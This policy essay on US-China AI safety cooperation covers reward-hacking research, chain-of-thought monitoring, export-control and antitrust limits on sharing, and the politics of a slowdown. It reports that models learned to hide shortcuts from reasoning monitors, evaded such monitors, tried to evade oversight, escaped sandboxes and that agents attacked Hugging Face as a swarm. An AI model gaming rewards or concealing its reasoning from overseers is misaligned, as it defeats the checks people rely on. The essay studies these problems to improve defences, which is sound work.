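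China also has early experience with the security risks of AI agents. OpenClaw, an open-source agent, spread quickly through Chinese technology companies and local governments in early 2026. Regulators soon restricted its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies. China's computer emergency team warned that the agent could misunderstand a user's instructions and delete emails or important production data, and the industry ministry's vulnerability database carried a warning about its "blurred trust boundaries". AIIA, the industry alliance behind the 2024 safety commitments, told organisations to monitor agents in real time and be ready to shut them down.

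This advice is close to the principles for agents in a companion report to the Singapore Consensus, which include giving an agent as few permissions as possible and ensuring people can interrupt it. Western security engineers will find little new in these principles. They might learn more from what happened in China after offices across the country adopted the same agent within weeks and then received official warnings about it. Someone there may know whether the warnings reduced the number of deleted inboxes.

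Chinese developers know the most about releasing open weights. Bengio and colleagues describe careful filtering of training data as currently the hardest safeguard to remove from a released model. Moonshot filtered the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro and can explain how well this worked and what drawbacks it had. This information would help Western companies that publish weights, such as Mistral. It should also interest Anthropic, because anyone who stole Claude's weights could run the model without the safeguards on Anthropic's servers.

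Each side has part of a good system for reporting incidents. Chinese guidelines from September 2025 sort incidents involving generative AI into ten types and four levels of severity. The EU's code of practice sets a deadline of two days for reporting a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. California requires a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The new incident channel between Washington and Beijing has neither severity levels nor deadlines, and its designers could borrow both.

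### An exchange about reward hacking

Reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing the intended task, is a good subject for a first exchange. Engineers in both countries face the problem and already publish papers about it. Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek have each learned something about it that the other two could use.

Google learned by accident that penalizing a model for shortcuts in its written reasoning, the notes it produces on its way to an answer, can teach it not to mention them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google applied such a penalty. Open mentions of shortcuts fell by 61%, which would have convinced anyone reading the notes that the training was working, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

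Google therefore avoids training a model against the monitors that read its reasoning. Instead, it uses what the monitors find to fix its training environments, and it urges other companies to keep reasoning readable too. Readable reasoning is still not a complete safeguard. Mowshowitz reports that Argon can often get past such a monitor when it has a reason to, although doing so makes it worse at hard tasks.

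In *The Verification Horizon*, Alibaba's Qwen team describes logging every command an agent ran, every network connection it made and every file it opened while working on a programming task. A monitor compares this log with a list of suspicious patterns, such as looking up the original fix on GitHub, and lowers the agent's reward when it finds one. After each stretch of training, another AI agent reviews a sample of attempts for new tricks to add to the list. On one of the three benchmarks, the share of attempts that set off the monitor fell from 51% to 2%. In the run without a monitor, the pass rate stayed high late in training while the number of honest solutions collapsed.

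DeepSeek's engineers mostly worked on the environment, restricting what agents could reach. The Qwen team had also cut off network access where a task did not need it and deleted the parts of a project's history that gave away the solution. It found that this was not enough, because a better agent looks for other shortcuts.

These results suggest three layers of defence. A company closes the holes it knows about, penalises shortcuts that show up in the agent's actions, and leaves the written reasoning alone so that people can still read it. But the second and third layers may conflict. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* describes training a small open-weight Qwen model on text puzzles and penalising certain words only in its answers. The results suggest that this can also make the reasoning less revealing. Innocent-looking reasoning tends to lead to innocent-looking answers,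 so training that rewards the answers also rewards the reasoning that came before them. If the same thing happens with actions, the Qwen team's monitor may have been training the agent to leave its shortcuts out of its written reasoning.

Neither company has published an answer to this, and they could find one together:

1. Google tells the Qwen team how it defined a shortcut and how it decided whether the model had mentioned one.
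2. The Qwen team takes its two models, one trained with the monitor and one without, and collects 100 shortcuts from each. The unmonitored model set off the monitor in about 38% of attempts, so that takes roughly 265 attempts. The other did so in 1.3%, so it needs more than 7,600.
3. Someone reads the reasoning behind all 200 shortcuts and counts how often the model admitted what it was doing. Suppose the unmonitored model did so 85 times. If the monitored one did so 80 times, penalising actions has done little harm. If it did so 40 times, Google's problem has come back by another route.
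4. The Qwen team sends Google the two counts. Google learns whether it could safely train on what its action monitors find, without having to risk a flagship model to find out.
5. DeepSeek sends both companies a list of the types of holes it has closed, and they check their own systems for the same ones.

The first question, about capability, is hard to answer because a good method against reward hacking can also help to build a stronger coding agent. The Qwen team's monitor, for example, also made its model better at honest programming. Alibaba has already made its method public, but an American official could reasonably object if Google shared an equivalent one in return. Under the five steps, the two sides would avoid this problem by exchanging definitions, counts and types of holes, but not training code.

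The companies should keep the list of suspicious patterns and any hole that is still open private, because either would expose a weakness. They could compare their monitors without revealing how the monitors work if each company ran its own on the same 1,000 recorded attempts by an open-weight model and shared only which attempts it flagged. This would also make their published figures easier to interpret. Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors at finding and fixing* (2026) reports that Google's newer Carbon model tried to cheat in 0.4% of cases on Terminal-Bench 4.0 and never succeeded. The Qwen team reported 1.3% for attempts and 0.56% for successes, but it used different tasks and a different monitor, so the figures don't show which model cheats less.

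The Qwen team cannot download Gemini to confirm Google's result, but it can check the result fairly easily by deliberately repeating the mistake with one of its own small models. Other researchers already study reward hacking this way. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) describes experiments on open-weight models from Alibaba, Google and Meta, using difficult programming problems. The researchers checked by hand 400 solutions that their automatic rule had labelled as hacks, and confirmed every one. That shows the rule raises few false alarms, but not how many hacks it missed. Running two companies' monitors over the same attempts would help estimate that number, because one might catch hacks the other overlooked.

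A wider agreement to keep models' reasoning readable would also be worthwhile. In July 2025 about forty researchers asked developers to test how well people can monitor their models' reasoning and to publish the results with each model. According to TNW (2026), the group included staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon, Meta, Google DeepMind, Redwood Research and Britain's AI Security Institute. TNW lists no Chinese company, although anyone who builds on an open-weight Chinese model inherits any tendency to conceal that the model acquired in training. American companies could not present the idea as a lesson for China, because TNW also reports that when OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra tried to evade oversight, its reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

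### The three questions applied to other items

The answers for other items vary a good deal, and they often depend on how much detail the sender includes.

| Item | Does it raise capability? | Does it expose a weakness? | Can the receiver check it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How staff apply a safety framework | No | A little, if it shows which tests they skip | Only with inside access |
| Methods for testing whether a model helps with weapons | Not the general design; the questions and answers could | No | Yes, on an open-weight model |
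| Results of those tests | No | Yes, they show what the model can do | Only if the weights are open |
| Experience with China's 31-risk tests | No | A little, if companies admit to training for the test | Partly, by running the tests on open models |
| Rules for agents' permissions and shutdown | A little, since reliable agents are more useful | No | Yes |
| Filters that remove hacking material from training data | Yes, if they show which material teaches hacking | No | Yes, by training two small models |
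| An incident report, after the repair | Very little | Yes, for anyone who has not made the same repair | Partly, from the victim's records |
| Unpatched flaws in open-source software | Yes | Yes, for everyone who uses the software | Yes |

The last item does worst on the first two questions, yet it belongs to one of the two topics that Kimmel's former officials thought feasible. Companies in both countries run the same open-source software, so a flaw that a model finds in it can be used to attack either country until someone repairs it. Each government would also be tempted to keep the most useful flaws for its own spies. It is safer for whoever finds a flaw to tell the software's maintainers, and to tell the other country once a repair is available. The two sides could still freely discuss how to get repairs out faster.

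Tests of whether a model could help someone make a weapon need a similar compromise. Kimmel's panel rated the subject highly, but good test questions about making a pathogen, together with the correct answers, are partly instructions for making one. IAPS would let experts discuss how to govern evaluations of any kind, but it recommends sharing technical details only for tests of whether a model could evade human oversight. An American and a Chinese company could therefore agree on how much help a model can give a novice before it is too much, and each write its own questions.

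Western researchers have the advantage on the third question. A researcher at Google can download a model from DeepSeek or Z.ai and test its developers' claims, while a researcher at DeepSeek has to trust most of what Google reports about Gemini. Bengio and colleagues want research into hardware that would let a company prove it was keeping a promise without revealing its secrets. Until that hardware exists, Western companies could let Chinese researchers check more of their work by repeating their most important safety experiments on a small open model and publishing the weights.

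## What company researchers are legally free to share

Export rules in both countries mostly exempt material that is already public, so repeating an experiment on a small open model and publishing the weights is useful and legally simple. Employment contracts usually forbid researchers from sharing unpublished work without permission, so they first need to consult the company's lawyer. The lawyer must then consider export controls in both countries, competition law and, in China, duties to report to the state.

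### American controls on technical information

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover software, source code and electronic transfers of non-public technical data as well as shipped goods (Hoefer, 2026, *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*), so an engineer's email can count as an export.

Under the "deemed export" rule, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States also counts as exporting it to that person's home country. Showing controlled code to a Chinese colleague in San Francisco could therefore require the same licence as sending it to Hangzhou, unless the colleague is a US permanent resident.

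"Technology" here means only information that someone needs to develop, produce or use a product. A method for training a model might qualify, but an account of how Anthropic's managers decided to delay a release probably would not. Governance researchers most want to discuss this second kind of information.

The status of model weights is less clear. In January 2025 the Biden administration put the weights of some models on the control list. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the Trump administration rescinded that rule in May 2025. But *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models*, by the law firm Mayer Brown on Mondaq, describes only a policy of not enforcing it. Either way, a company's lawyer has no working list to consult. BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company through an "is informed" letter, which, according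 to Lawfare, takes effect immediately and without public consultation.

### The June order

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic such a letter on June 12, 2026. It required Anthropic to get a licence before providing Mythos 5 or Fable 5 "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to Bloomberg's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The company believed that officials had acted because someone had found a way round Fable's safeguards against hacking.

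The order also applied to Anthropic's foreign employees, including those in the United States. On June 26 Lutnick exempted them and a list of trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos (Tech Policy Press, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*). Four days later he lifted the controls on both models.

The letter treated access to a model as an export, which Commerce had never done before. Companies had read BIS opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 to mean that using software over the internet is not an export if nobody hands over the technology or source code behind it. Congress was also considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, and Mayer Brown's lawyers reasonably ask why BIS would need the bill if it already had the power.

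Commerce's best reply is probably that access makes distillation possible, but the Harvard Law Review offers a good analogy against this. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the version a computer runs, is not a deemed export, even though an expert can sometimes work out the source code from it. If that possibility does not make object code a controlled release, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make a chatbot's answer one.

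The objections look stronger than the government's case, but a company can take only limited comfort from that. According to R Street's *The Fable Fiasco*, President Trump's executive order earlier that month had explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing of frontier models, and the letter arrived anyway. *Ceasefire Not Peace Treaty*, a commentary by the law firm Spencer Fane, notes that Commerce has set no criteria for bringing the controls back and promised no hearing or appeal. So if an Anthropic researcher wanted to give someone at Alibaba an account on an unreleased model, the company's lawyers would have to consider a rule that may not exist and could return overnight.

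### Sanctions and the distillation dispute

What an American researcher may legally share can depend on which company receives it. The Commerce Department's Entity List names foreign organisations to which Americans generally cannot send anything covered by the export regulations without a licence, even technology that other Chinese companies could receive freely. Commerce added Z.ai to the list in January 2025. An American researcher can still discuss published papers with Z.ai's staff, because the regulations don't cover published information, but emailing them unpublished test code could require a licence.

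Other developers could be added to the Entity List. In July 2026, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wrote that "sanctions and Entity List designations will be on the table" (quoted in Uren, 2026, *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*). But in June Commerce had postponed adding more than 100 Chinese companies, according to a trade bulletin from Shenzhen's commerce authorities, and in October The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* still described US sanctions on the industry as potential.

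Treasury sanctions could restrict more than the Entity List does, because they can cover services as well as technology. But the law that authorizes them exempts "informational materials", which presumably include papers.

The threats are a response to distillation. On September 8 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six companies of copying American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. dpa-AFX's *US Accuses Chinese AI Firms On Theft Of American AI Capabilities* (2026) names them as DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies used networks of fraudulent accounts, bulk queries and prompts designed to extract the models' hidden reasoning, and bought premium subscriptions in bulk to share among developers. According to the agencies' statement, quoted in Rozen and Vicens's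 *US accuses Chinese AI firms of ‘malicious’ copying of AI technology* (2026), the companies did this "likely with Chinese government awareness".

Beijing denied the US claims, and its foreign ministry attributed China's progress to self-reliance. AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the commerce ministry called the claims groundless and promised "resolute countermeasures" if Washington used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. The ministry also called distillation a common practice that American companies use too, which fits awkwardly with the denial because it is a weaker defence.

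Even if Moonshot copied a great deal through distillation, it could still owe most of its progress to its own engineers. Dean Ball of OpenAI, one of the companies it allegedly copied from, wrote that he did not think distillation could explain away Kimi K3's performance.

The countermeasures may hinder safety researchers more than the accusation does. The three agencies advised American companies to verify identities more strictly, look for unusual patterns of use and move suspected distillers to less capable models, though they acknowledged that legitimate users could suffer. A Chinese safety researcher who sends Claude 10,000 test questions looks a lot like a distiller, and if Anthropic quietly switched that researcher to a weaker model, the results would be wrong for no visible reason. The claim about hidden reasoning would also make Google reluctant to send Alibaba the full reasoning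 behind each of Gemini's shortcuts, although it could share how often Gemini mentioned them.

### Competition law and the Frontier Model Forum

American companies face legal risks even when they talk only to each other. The Sherman Act prohibits competitors from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to delay their next models by three months, their customers would have fewer products to choose from, and a court might not accept safety as a justification. Discussing release plans is risky even without an explicit agreement, because a plaintiff could use the conversation as evidence that the companies had agreed.

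Sharing technical warnings carries much less antitrust risk. In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission told companies that sharing information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns if the sharing was properly designed.

The Frontier Model Forum works mostly in this safer area. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it as an industry non-profit in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. In March 2025 the Forum announced that its members had signed an agreement to share three kinds of information: flaws in models or their safeguards, threats such as attempts to break into or manipulate models, and capabilities that could cause serious harm. An OpenAI engineer who finds a prompt that defeats a common safeguard can therefore warn Anthropic under terms that both companies' lawyers have already accepted. No equivalent agreement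 covers DeepSeek or Alibaba, so sending either company the same warning would need its own legal review.

Agreements about the pace of development carry much more legal risk. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to the Associated Press. They allege that the companies' leaders made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown. The case looks hard to win, because executives who say similar things in public have not necessarily agreed to anything. But it gives lawyers a reason to worry about private meetings, where plaintiffs might look for better evidence.

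Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work need not wait for one. Both are partly right, because two companies can compare failed safeguards without a waiver but would risk breaking antitrust law if they agreed on a joint release schedule without one.

A waiver would also be of limited use in talks with Chinese companies. It would bind only American authorities, and China's Anti-Monopoly Law also bans agreements between competitors to limit output or hold back new technology. American and Chinese researchers would be safest discussing how to run a test and leaving each company to decide alone how to respond to the result.

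### What China proposed in October

On October 16, 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to the country's catalogue of prohibited and restricted exports. The proposal would ban the export of six of the AI technologies and require a licence for the other 17, according to the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal. China defines a technology export broadly, as a transfer abroad through trade, investment or "economic and technological cooperation" (translated in Geopolitechs' *MOFCOM Tightens Export Controls on Gallium Extraction and Battery Cathode Material Technologies*). A joint safety project could count as such cooperation.

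The table lists the entries that matter most to a safety researcher, taken mainly from Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) and the Beijing firm's analysis.

| Technology | Threshold | Proposed rule |
|---|---|---|
| A large model's weights, key checkpoints, source code, architecture, and training and inference methods | At least 10^26 operations in training, or at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the global top ten on certain measures | Licence |
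| Models trained on "important data", which could endanger security or the economy if leaked | Any use, unless the data is lawfully public, or makes up at most 0.1% of the total and meets other conditions | Licence |
| Models trained on "core data", a more sensitive category | Any use | Ban |
| AI that helps find software flaws | Specified benchmarks | Licence |
| AI that writes malicious code and alters it to avoid detection | Specified benchmarks, and able to attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Ban |
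| Agents that plan, use tools or work together | Specified benchmarks | Licence |
| High-performance agents for critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems | Use in those settings | Ban |

The compute threshold is the least important for now. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) cites estimates that no Chinese model released by October 20 had reached 10^26 operations, and that the largest had used about a fifth of that. Four had passed 2 trillion parameters: Kimi K3, Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 and two versions of Alibaba's Qwen3.8. The parameter threshold covers more Chinese models because developers short of chips favor very large models that save computing by using only a small part of the model for each task.

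The top-ten threshold is the vaguest. The ministries don't specify a ranking. The possible measures include overall performance, how often people use the model and "safety performance", so a developer could need a licence partly because its model was unusually safe.

Some other entries also cover safety work. The draft would restrict the best detectors of AI-generated content and ban the export of some that check data crossing China's borders. Colville adds that it would also ban the export of AI with high success rates at escaping sandboxes or copying itself. A Chinese team might well build such an agent to test its own defences. If the ministries keep this entry, the team could not send the agent to the UK AI Security Institute, though it could presumably describe the experiment.

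### Public material and automatic licences

The draft exempts technology that has already entered the public domain, for example through a paper or an open-source release. It is less clear about the act of making technology public. Open-sourcing restricted technology would qualify for an "automatic licence", but the ministries do not list a first academic publication among the cases that qualify. Banned technology cannot get an automatic licence at all. A method could therefore be free to export once it is in a paper, while submitting that paper to a foreign journal might itself be an export. The ministries probably did not intend this, and final rules could easily fix it.

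The authorities must grant an automatic licence to anyone who applies properly, which lets the state see what is leaving the country without deciding each case. In National Law Review's translation, China's Foreign Trade Law provides for such licences only for goods. The commerce ministry promises that exporters of AI technology will basically be able to export as soon as they report, but it has no established procedure for technology, and Colville notes that automatic licences for imported goods usually take ten working days. That delay would matter a lot for a warning about a live attack, though hardly at all for a joint paper.

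Two of the other qualifying cases, work on international standards and joint research that uses overseas resources, could help safety researchers. If Alibaba and Google ran the reward-hacking comparison together, Alibaba could try to qualify under the joint research case, although nobody has defined "overseas resources".

The Chinese draft is more permissive about remote access to models than Lutnick's letter was. According to the ministry's answers published by Xinhua, letting foreigners use a restricted model through an app or an online service would not count as a technology export. Installing the model on infrastructure abroad would, though an automatic licence may be available if the infrastructure is the company's own cloud.

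The draft still gives Beijing new leverage. Colville points to China's controls on rare earths, where the ministry disrupted world supply by processing ordinary licences slowly. He expects the ministry to monitor AI releases more than obstruct them, which seems right given how much China's AI strategy depends on open models. But a slow official could hold up a release without any change to the rules.

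### What already applies

The ministries do not appear to have adopted the draft by December 5, 2026. The consultation closed on November 15, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), dated December 3, still describes the changes as proposed. The firm may have written it some days earlier, but Chinese and English news coverage shows no sign of a final list.

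However, one part, in force since October 16, requires anyone exporting a technology on the draft list to register first with the commerce ministry. This includes exports that had begun but not finished by then. The duty covers selling the technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, letting a foreigner take control of it, and anything else the ministry specifies. Exporters must judge for themselves whether they are covered.

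Registration is not a licence, and it seems to be quick. DeepSeek and MiniMax had both registered and completed open-source releases or overseas licensing within a week, according to a state broadcaster's social media account cited in ITHome's *DeepSeek、MiniMax 已顺利履行登记手续，完成开源和海外授权使用*. State media had good reason to publicise smooth cases, and both companies are large, so their experience is weak evidence of how a startup would fare.

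A conversation about how to test for deception does not obviously fit any of the listed triggers, but handing over unpublished software that finds security flaws might. The promised exemptions and automatic licences are still in draft, and Jincheng Tongda & Neal warns companies not to treat them as already in force.

### Incidents and software flaws

National measures issued in 2025 require Chinese companies to report serious incidents to the authorities. Colville does not describe any ban on also telling a foreign company, but a cautious lawyer at Moonshot would want the regulator's approval first, particularly if the incident had involved a government system.

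The rules on software flaws are stricter. China's 2021 regulations on vulnerabilities in network products require a product's maker to report a flaw to the industry ministry within two days of learning about it. They also forbid anyone to share details of an undisclosed flaw with foreign organisations or individuals other than the product's maker. So a DeepSeek researcher whose agent found a flaw in Google's Chrome browser could tell Google but not Anthropic. Most security researchers would recommend something close to this anyway.

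The two-day rule could also discourage American companies from reporting flaws to Chinese ones. If Google found a flaw in DeepSeek's software and told DeepSeek privately, the Chinese government would hear about it two days later, perhaps before DeepSeek had repaired it. American officials suspect that Chinese intelligence uses such reports, so Google might hesitate to tell DeepSeek if many American companies ran the same software.

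American rules are more permissive about this kind of warning. BIS controls some technology for developing intrusion software, but it exempts information exchanged to disclose a vulnerability or respond to an incident. Entity List restrictions are separate, so a lawyer would still have to check who was receiving the warning.

Z.ai's removal of its list of flaws found by GLM-5.3 shows that companies may be more cautious than the written rules require. If the list held only public flaws, as Z.ai said, the ban on sharing undisclosed ones did not obviously require the company to remove it. Quiet official pressure or nervous lawyers are more likely explanations. The removal deprived foreign researchers of a convenient record of what the model could do and gave them reason to doubt that a Chinese counterpart will share everything the law allows.

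### Five things a researcher might share

The answers below assume that the researcher's employer has agreed and that the material contains no state secrets or classified information.

| Item | American rules | Chinese rules | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A published paper | Outside the export regulations, even if the reader works for a company on the Entity List | Exempt under the draft once it is public | Whether publishing a listed Chinese technology for the first time would itself need a licence |
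| A test method | Free if published. Unpublished code may need a licence, and is riskiest if the recipient is on the Entity List | Free unless it contains a listed technology, such as a powerful tool for finding flaws. Exporters of listed technology may have to register now | Whether a shared safety project counts as joint research using "overseas resources" |
| A test result | A score is probably not controlled technology, but a working attack might be. Competition law is a concern if the companies also discuss release plans | The draft covers technologies, not scores. The ban on sharing undisclosed software flaws still applies | How much detail turns a result into controlled technology |
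| An incident report | Exchanges needed for incident response are exempt from the controls on intrusion software. Entity List rules still apply | Serious incidents go to the authorities. Details of an undisclosed flaw can go abroad only to the product's maker | Whether a Chinese company can warn a foreign one before officials approve, and whether the governments' new incident channel will help |
| Model access | No general licence requirement for online access, but Commerce imposed one on Anthropic in June and could do so again. Companies may also block suspected distillers | Online access is outside the draft. Unpublished weights above the thresholds would need a licence, and exporters may have to register now | Whether Commerce can lawfully treat access as an export, and how quickly China would issue automatic licences |

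## Whether rivals should hold this dialogue at all

Company researchers can lawfully share a good deal, and the two governments have already begun to talk. Critics on both sides think this is a mistake. Those in Washington argue that China will use the talks to gain time and information, while those in Beijing argue that Americans bring up safety to hold China back.

### The case from Washington

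Daniel Remler is one of the better-informed critics, because he led AI policy at the State Department under Biden and took part in the Geneva talks, according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. Kimmel, the former diplomat, favours talking but gives the critics' case a fair hearing. With one worry added about what the Chinese side might learn, it goes roughly like this:

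1. China gains when talks drag on, because they delay changes it doesn't want.
2. China makes vague promises and does not keep them.
3. Chinese officials and engineers learn from whatever the Americans explain.
4. China will ask for relief from chip controls in return for cooperating.
5. So the country that is ahead loses by talking.

A proposal by a Chinese advocate of dialogue gives some support to the worry about stalling. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a round of talks. The governments planned rounds for September and November. If they continued to meet every two months and Washington held back for a month before each round, it could impose new restrictions for only half the year.

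So far Washington has not acted as if it accepts this. Its rule on Chinese companies' use of American chips in overseas data centres took effect on November 19, the day Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The Trump administration has held back on sanctions, but NDTV attributes this mainly to China's control of rare earths, which American missile and drone makers need. China would have that leverage even if nobody discussed AI safety. Kimmel also points out that both governments can have reasons to hold talks without acting on them, such as adding an item to a summit's list of results.

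The critics' best example of a broken promise is the 2015 agreement not to knowingly support the hacking of trade secrets for commercial gain. To prove a breach, the US would have had to show that the Chinese government was behind the hackers and that it wanted to help a company rather than, for example, study a weapon, and Beijing could deny either claim.

A promise not to "knowingly release a dangerous model" would fail in the same way. A promise to report within 12 hours when an AI agent gets into someone else's computers would be easier to enforce, because the victim has records and nobody has to prove intent. The 2015 agreement is therefore a good argument only against promises that depend on what a party knew or intended.

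The 2023 case is more worrying for the new incident channel. During the dispute over a Chinese spy balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin tried to reach his counterpart on the Defense Telephone Link, which the two militaries had set up for crises, but the Chinese side did not connect the call. China also suspended military, law enforcement and climate talks after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022. Beijing seems to withdraw contact when it is angry, which is when a hotline is most needed.

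Still, Austin was no worse off than he would have been without the hotline. An unanswered hotline does real damage only if a government has come to rely on it. A warning about AI agents might also get a better reception than a call about a balloon, since the recipient would want to know which of its computers to check.

The worry that a rival will learn from the dialogue is the hardest to dismiss. In ChinaTalk's preview of the May summit, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said that learning to test a model for a dangerous ability can indirectly help a developer build that ability. He still favoured sharing fairly general information about tests, because Chinese companies' testing for frontier risks is nowhere near the American level and Americans would benefit if it improved. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026) suggests that neither side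 should explain how it gets models to disclose sensitive data, or share specialist knowledge in fields such as biology.

Information would also flow from China to the US. Jeannette Chu, who handled export controls at the American embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, thinks the US should keep talking, even for the sake of talking, because that is how it finds out what China is doing with AI. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) quotes her asking why Washington would cut itself off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it". This is a decent answer to American hawks, but it might well make Chinese officials unwilling to meet.

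### Chips for safety

Under a "chips for safety" deal, the US would ease its export controls on advanced AI chips and China would promise stronger safety measures. The American side rejected the idea in 2024, and Singer thinks it should do so again.

The deal would make some sense if a shortage of chips does lead Chinese labs to skimp on testing, as their developers told Graylin. But nothing would reserve the chips for safety tests, so the labs could use them to train any model they like. The US also couldn't get the chips back if China stopped keeping its side of the bargain, and China's compliance would be harder to measure than the number of chips delivered.

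It is not a reason to avoid talks, though, because the Americans can say no again. Even Chris McGuire, a former Biden official who wants much tighter chip controls, says such controls would not rule out cooperation on safety. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) quotes him as wanting talks that focus narrowly on safety and exclude export controls.

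Ordinary trade policy is probably a greater threat to the export controls than dialogue is. Trump has been open to selling China Nvidia's H200 chips, according to NDTV, and his openness didn't depend on a promise of safety tests. Beijing has avoided buying them because it wants to develop its own chip industry.

### The case from Beijing

Chinese officials and state newspapers make a different argument:

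1. China is behind in AI, and the US restricts the chips it needs to catch up.
2. The Americans who call for a slowdown also call for tighter restrictions on China.
3. A slowdown on their terms would preserve or widen the American lead.
4. So safety is a pretext for containing China.

The best test of this is *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that Dario Amodei of Anthropic published on September 12, eight days before the talks in New York. Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI systems are increasingly building their own successors, so progress has sped up sharply since the summer. The second is that the agents that attacked Hugging Face acted as a fanatically devoted group, and he worries that a more capable swarm could take over the internet within six to 12 months. He thinks an extra year or two of research before models reach critical abilities would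 greatly reduce the danger, because today's models, unlike those of 2023, are good enough to learn from.

He proposes three steps. Frontier companies would let outside evaluators work inside them, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes four levels of this coordination between governments, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

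Amodei also wrote that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger" to the US and the world. He urged Washington to withhold advanced chips, crack down on smuggling and stop distillation. According to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, he believes these measures could "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

The Chinese response was quick. Global Times counted 12 mentions of China in the essay and called it a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial. Xiang Ligang, a technology commentator, told the paper that Amodei contradicts himself by asking China to cooperate while trying to slow it down. Xiao Qian, who had argued for dialogue ten days earlier, told Global Times that Amodei wanted to protect his company from cheap Chinese models. The day after the essay appeared, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, accused "certain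 nations" of using their lead in AI to hinder other countries' innovation, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

The critics are right about what Amodei wants, and they could also have cited a paper Anthropic published on May 14, four months before he argued for slowing down. In the paper, which covers the state of the AI race in 2028, Anthropic argued for a bigger US lead and urged democracies not to make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, reports that in one of the paper's two scenarios the US keeps a lead of 12 to 24 months and dominates the writing of AI rules. The paper came out while Trump was in Beijing, and the newspaper called the timing inexplicable.

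"Pretext" is still the wrong word for Amodei's concern with safety. Two of his three steps fall mainly on companies in democracies, but if safety were only an excuse, he would want rules that burden China and spare Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reports that embedded evaluators have begun work at Anthropic and proposes legislation that would put speed limits on self-improving AI. Amodei also openly wants to contain China. He argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, so a bigger lead gives them more time for safety, though Chinese engineers who can't get chips may not care whether that reason is sincere.

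Washington gives Beijing more reason for its suspicion than Amodei does. Qian asked people there how large a lead the US would need to feel comfortable slowing down, and nobody had a clear answer. The policies she looked at imply that a larger lead is always better. If no lead is ever big enough, the restrictions on China will continue and the slowdown that was supposed to justify them will never come.

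The Chinese newspapers did not oppose talks. China Daily called the American companies' plan a response to Chinese competition, but it endorsed the coming dialogue and said the two countries should cooperate where neither can manage the consequences alone (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*). Global Times argued that excluding China would raise the risk of losing control of AI (NDTV, *Chinese Media Slams Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call As "Cold War Playbook"*). A week later, He Lifeng discussed AI with Bessent in New York.

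Beijing's real position seems closer to a late-August post by the state broadcaster CCTV, which many observers took as Beijing's conditions for the talks. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) describes two conditions. Under the first, the governments would separate genuine security threats from technological competition. Under the second, the US would prove that any rules bind its own companies, for instance by having third parties audit Anthropic. The think tank replies that the US already meets much of the second condition, because state attorneys general are investigating OpenAI and an Illinois law will require outside audits of frontier models from January 2028. That is a generous reading, since 2028 is a long way off and Washington still keeps its own testing framework secret.

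### Whether slowing down depends on China

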